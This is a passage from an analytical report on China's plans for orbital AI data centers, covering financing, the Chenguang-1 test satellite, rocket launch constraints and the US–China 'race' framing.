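Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) describes the credit lines as financing commitments from state-owned or state-linked banks. They show political support, but a credit line is only money a company may be able to borrow. Even if Orbital Chenguang borrowed all of it, the money would cover about a quarter of the $35 billion that Forethought estimates one gigawatt in orbit would cost with launches at $100 per kilogram.

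The first test satellite, Chenguang-1, was due in late 2025 or early 2026 and launched on July 24, 2026. It apparently shared a rocket with the two new Three-Body satellites, since 北京日报's *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026) gives the same launch site and time, 7:33 a.m., as the reports of their launch.

Chenguang-1, which carries a server with eight AI processors, weighs about 400 kilograms and has a maximum power of six kilowatts, six times as much as Google's October satellite, according to 北京青年报's *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行 北京面向全国开放卫星在轨算力* (2026). That works out to about 67 kilograms per kilowatt, which is above Turyshev's range of 34 to 59, even though his figures count only power that reaches the chips.

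By late November the satellite had run six models for outside users and done some training as well as inference. The institute is opening it to companies across China and plans to speed up work on a second-generation test satellite in 2027. Its consortium has grown from 24 members to 54 in a year.

Some of the publicity misrepresents the engineering. Cheng Bin, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, told Beijing Daily that space is a natural cold store at −269°C. This leaves out the large radiators that a satellite needs.

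### The state contractor and other companies

China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the main state space contractor, has an even more ambitious schedule. It wants a gigawatt of orbital data centers during the 2026–2030 five-year plan. China in Space says it is unclear whether CASC would build them or coordinate private companies. No satellite is publicly known to have flown under the program.

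Caixin Global (2026) reports that Beijing Zhongke Tiansuan, a startup founded in 2024, wants 10,000 GPUs in orbit by 2030 and a solar array of one square kilometer. With 22% efficient cells, the array would produce about 300 megawatts, roughly 30 times what 10,000 one-kilowatt GPUs would use. This mismatch suggests the plan is still rough, though the array may be meant for a later stage. The company and two partners aim to fly a pair of demonstration satellites by March 2027.

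A different company with a similar name, Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan, began launching its own network in July 2026, according to Reuters' *Shanghai Xingshu launches first constellation of its space-based computing project* (2026). The company plans to build the network in three phases and open it to other users.

### China's rockets

The computing satellites launched in May 2025, July 2026 and October 2026 all flew on expendable rockets. Such rockets are good enough when the goal is to process satellite data, since a few small satellites can be worth an expensive launch. But Wang and colleagues think orbital data centers need fully reusable heavy rockets.

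At Turyshev's ratios, a one-gigawatt system would weigh 34,000 to 59,000 tonnes. A Long March 5B, China's most powerful rocket in service at the start of 2026, can lift about 25 tonnes to low orbit, so lifting the system would take at least 1,360 launches. The entire Long March family had flown 648 times between 1970 and June 2026 (Guangming Online, *China launches new satellite group for commercial constellation*, 2026).

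Price is as big a problem. If Orbital Chenguang spent its whole credit line on launching the lighter, 34,000-tonne version, it could pay only about $250 per kilogram and would have nothing left for satellites.

China is developing reusable rockets. Zhuque-3, built by the private company LandSpace, and the state-built Long March 12A both reached orbit on their first flights in December 2025, but both boosters crashed during landing attempts. SpaceX landed its first orbital booster ten years earlier and took another 15 months to refly one. A successful Chinese landing would therefore be only a first step toward cheaper launches.

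Flight rates are rising. LandSpace launched the October satellites on a Zhuque-2E 29 days after that rocket's previous flight, which works out to about 13 flights a year. China as a whole made about 90 orbital launches in 2025, compared with SpaceX's 165. The Beijing official responsible for the data center plan told 北京日报 that the data centers and reusable rockets could together form a new industry. That makes sense as industrial policy, because the data centers would give the rockets something to carry, but the plan also depends on reusable rockets, which China had not yet mastered when it announced the project.

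### The argument from competition

American writers and officials often present orbital data centers as part of a race with China. A week after The Wall Street Journal reported Google's talks with SpaceX, the University of Virginia's national security institute published *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (NSDPI, 2026). The paper argues that keeping an edge in the "AI race" will require terawatts of power and that orbit could be a strategic alternative to overloaded grids. When the FCC approved SpaceX's million satellites in November, Newsweek mentioned the race in its headline.

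Tom's Hardware's *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers* describes a new space computing center in Beijing as a "forced" alliance and a challenge to SpaceX. It repeats the research firm SemiAnalysis's observation that China acted a week before Musk presented the AI1 satellite. The timing means little, since Beijing had announced its orbital data center plan more than six months earlier. The Beijing government's own *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026) describes a company working with an industry alliance on chips, satellites and other technology.

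The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warns more broadly in *The Final Frontier* (2025) that China's commercial space companies also serve its military and that the state directs much of their growth. The concern has some basis for satellites that analyze their own pictures, since 张 and colleagues name monitoring military targets as a use for satellites that can learn in orbit. But quickly finding a ship or a missile launcher takes a few chips near the camera, not a gigawatt data center, so the concern is a poor argument for building Suncatcher or Starmind faster.

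Chinese sources also use competitive language. The Qingdao News report says the first launch would help China seize the commanding heights of a future industry. Zhejiang Lab's director, Wang Jian, sounds more patient. He says there is no need to rush to decide what the network will be used for.

There is some evidence of a race to test hardware. China flew an eight-processor server two months before Google flew four TPUs, although Starcloud had put an H100 in orbit before either. Companies in China and the United States also want to sell orbital computing to customers on Earth.

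The evidence for a race to build large orbital data centers is much weaker. Beijing added 22,000 petaflops of AI computing on the ground in the first half of 2026, according to 北京日报. At that rate, the city adds the equivalent of Chenguang-1's rated capacity about every five hours. Even this overstates the satellite's relative capacity, because its rating is in INT4, a low-precision format. If China expected orbital computing to determine who leads in AI soon, it would probably be launching more than a few test satellites.
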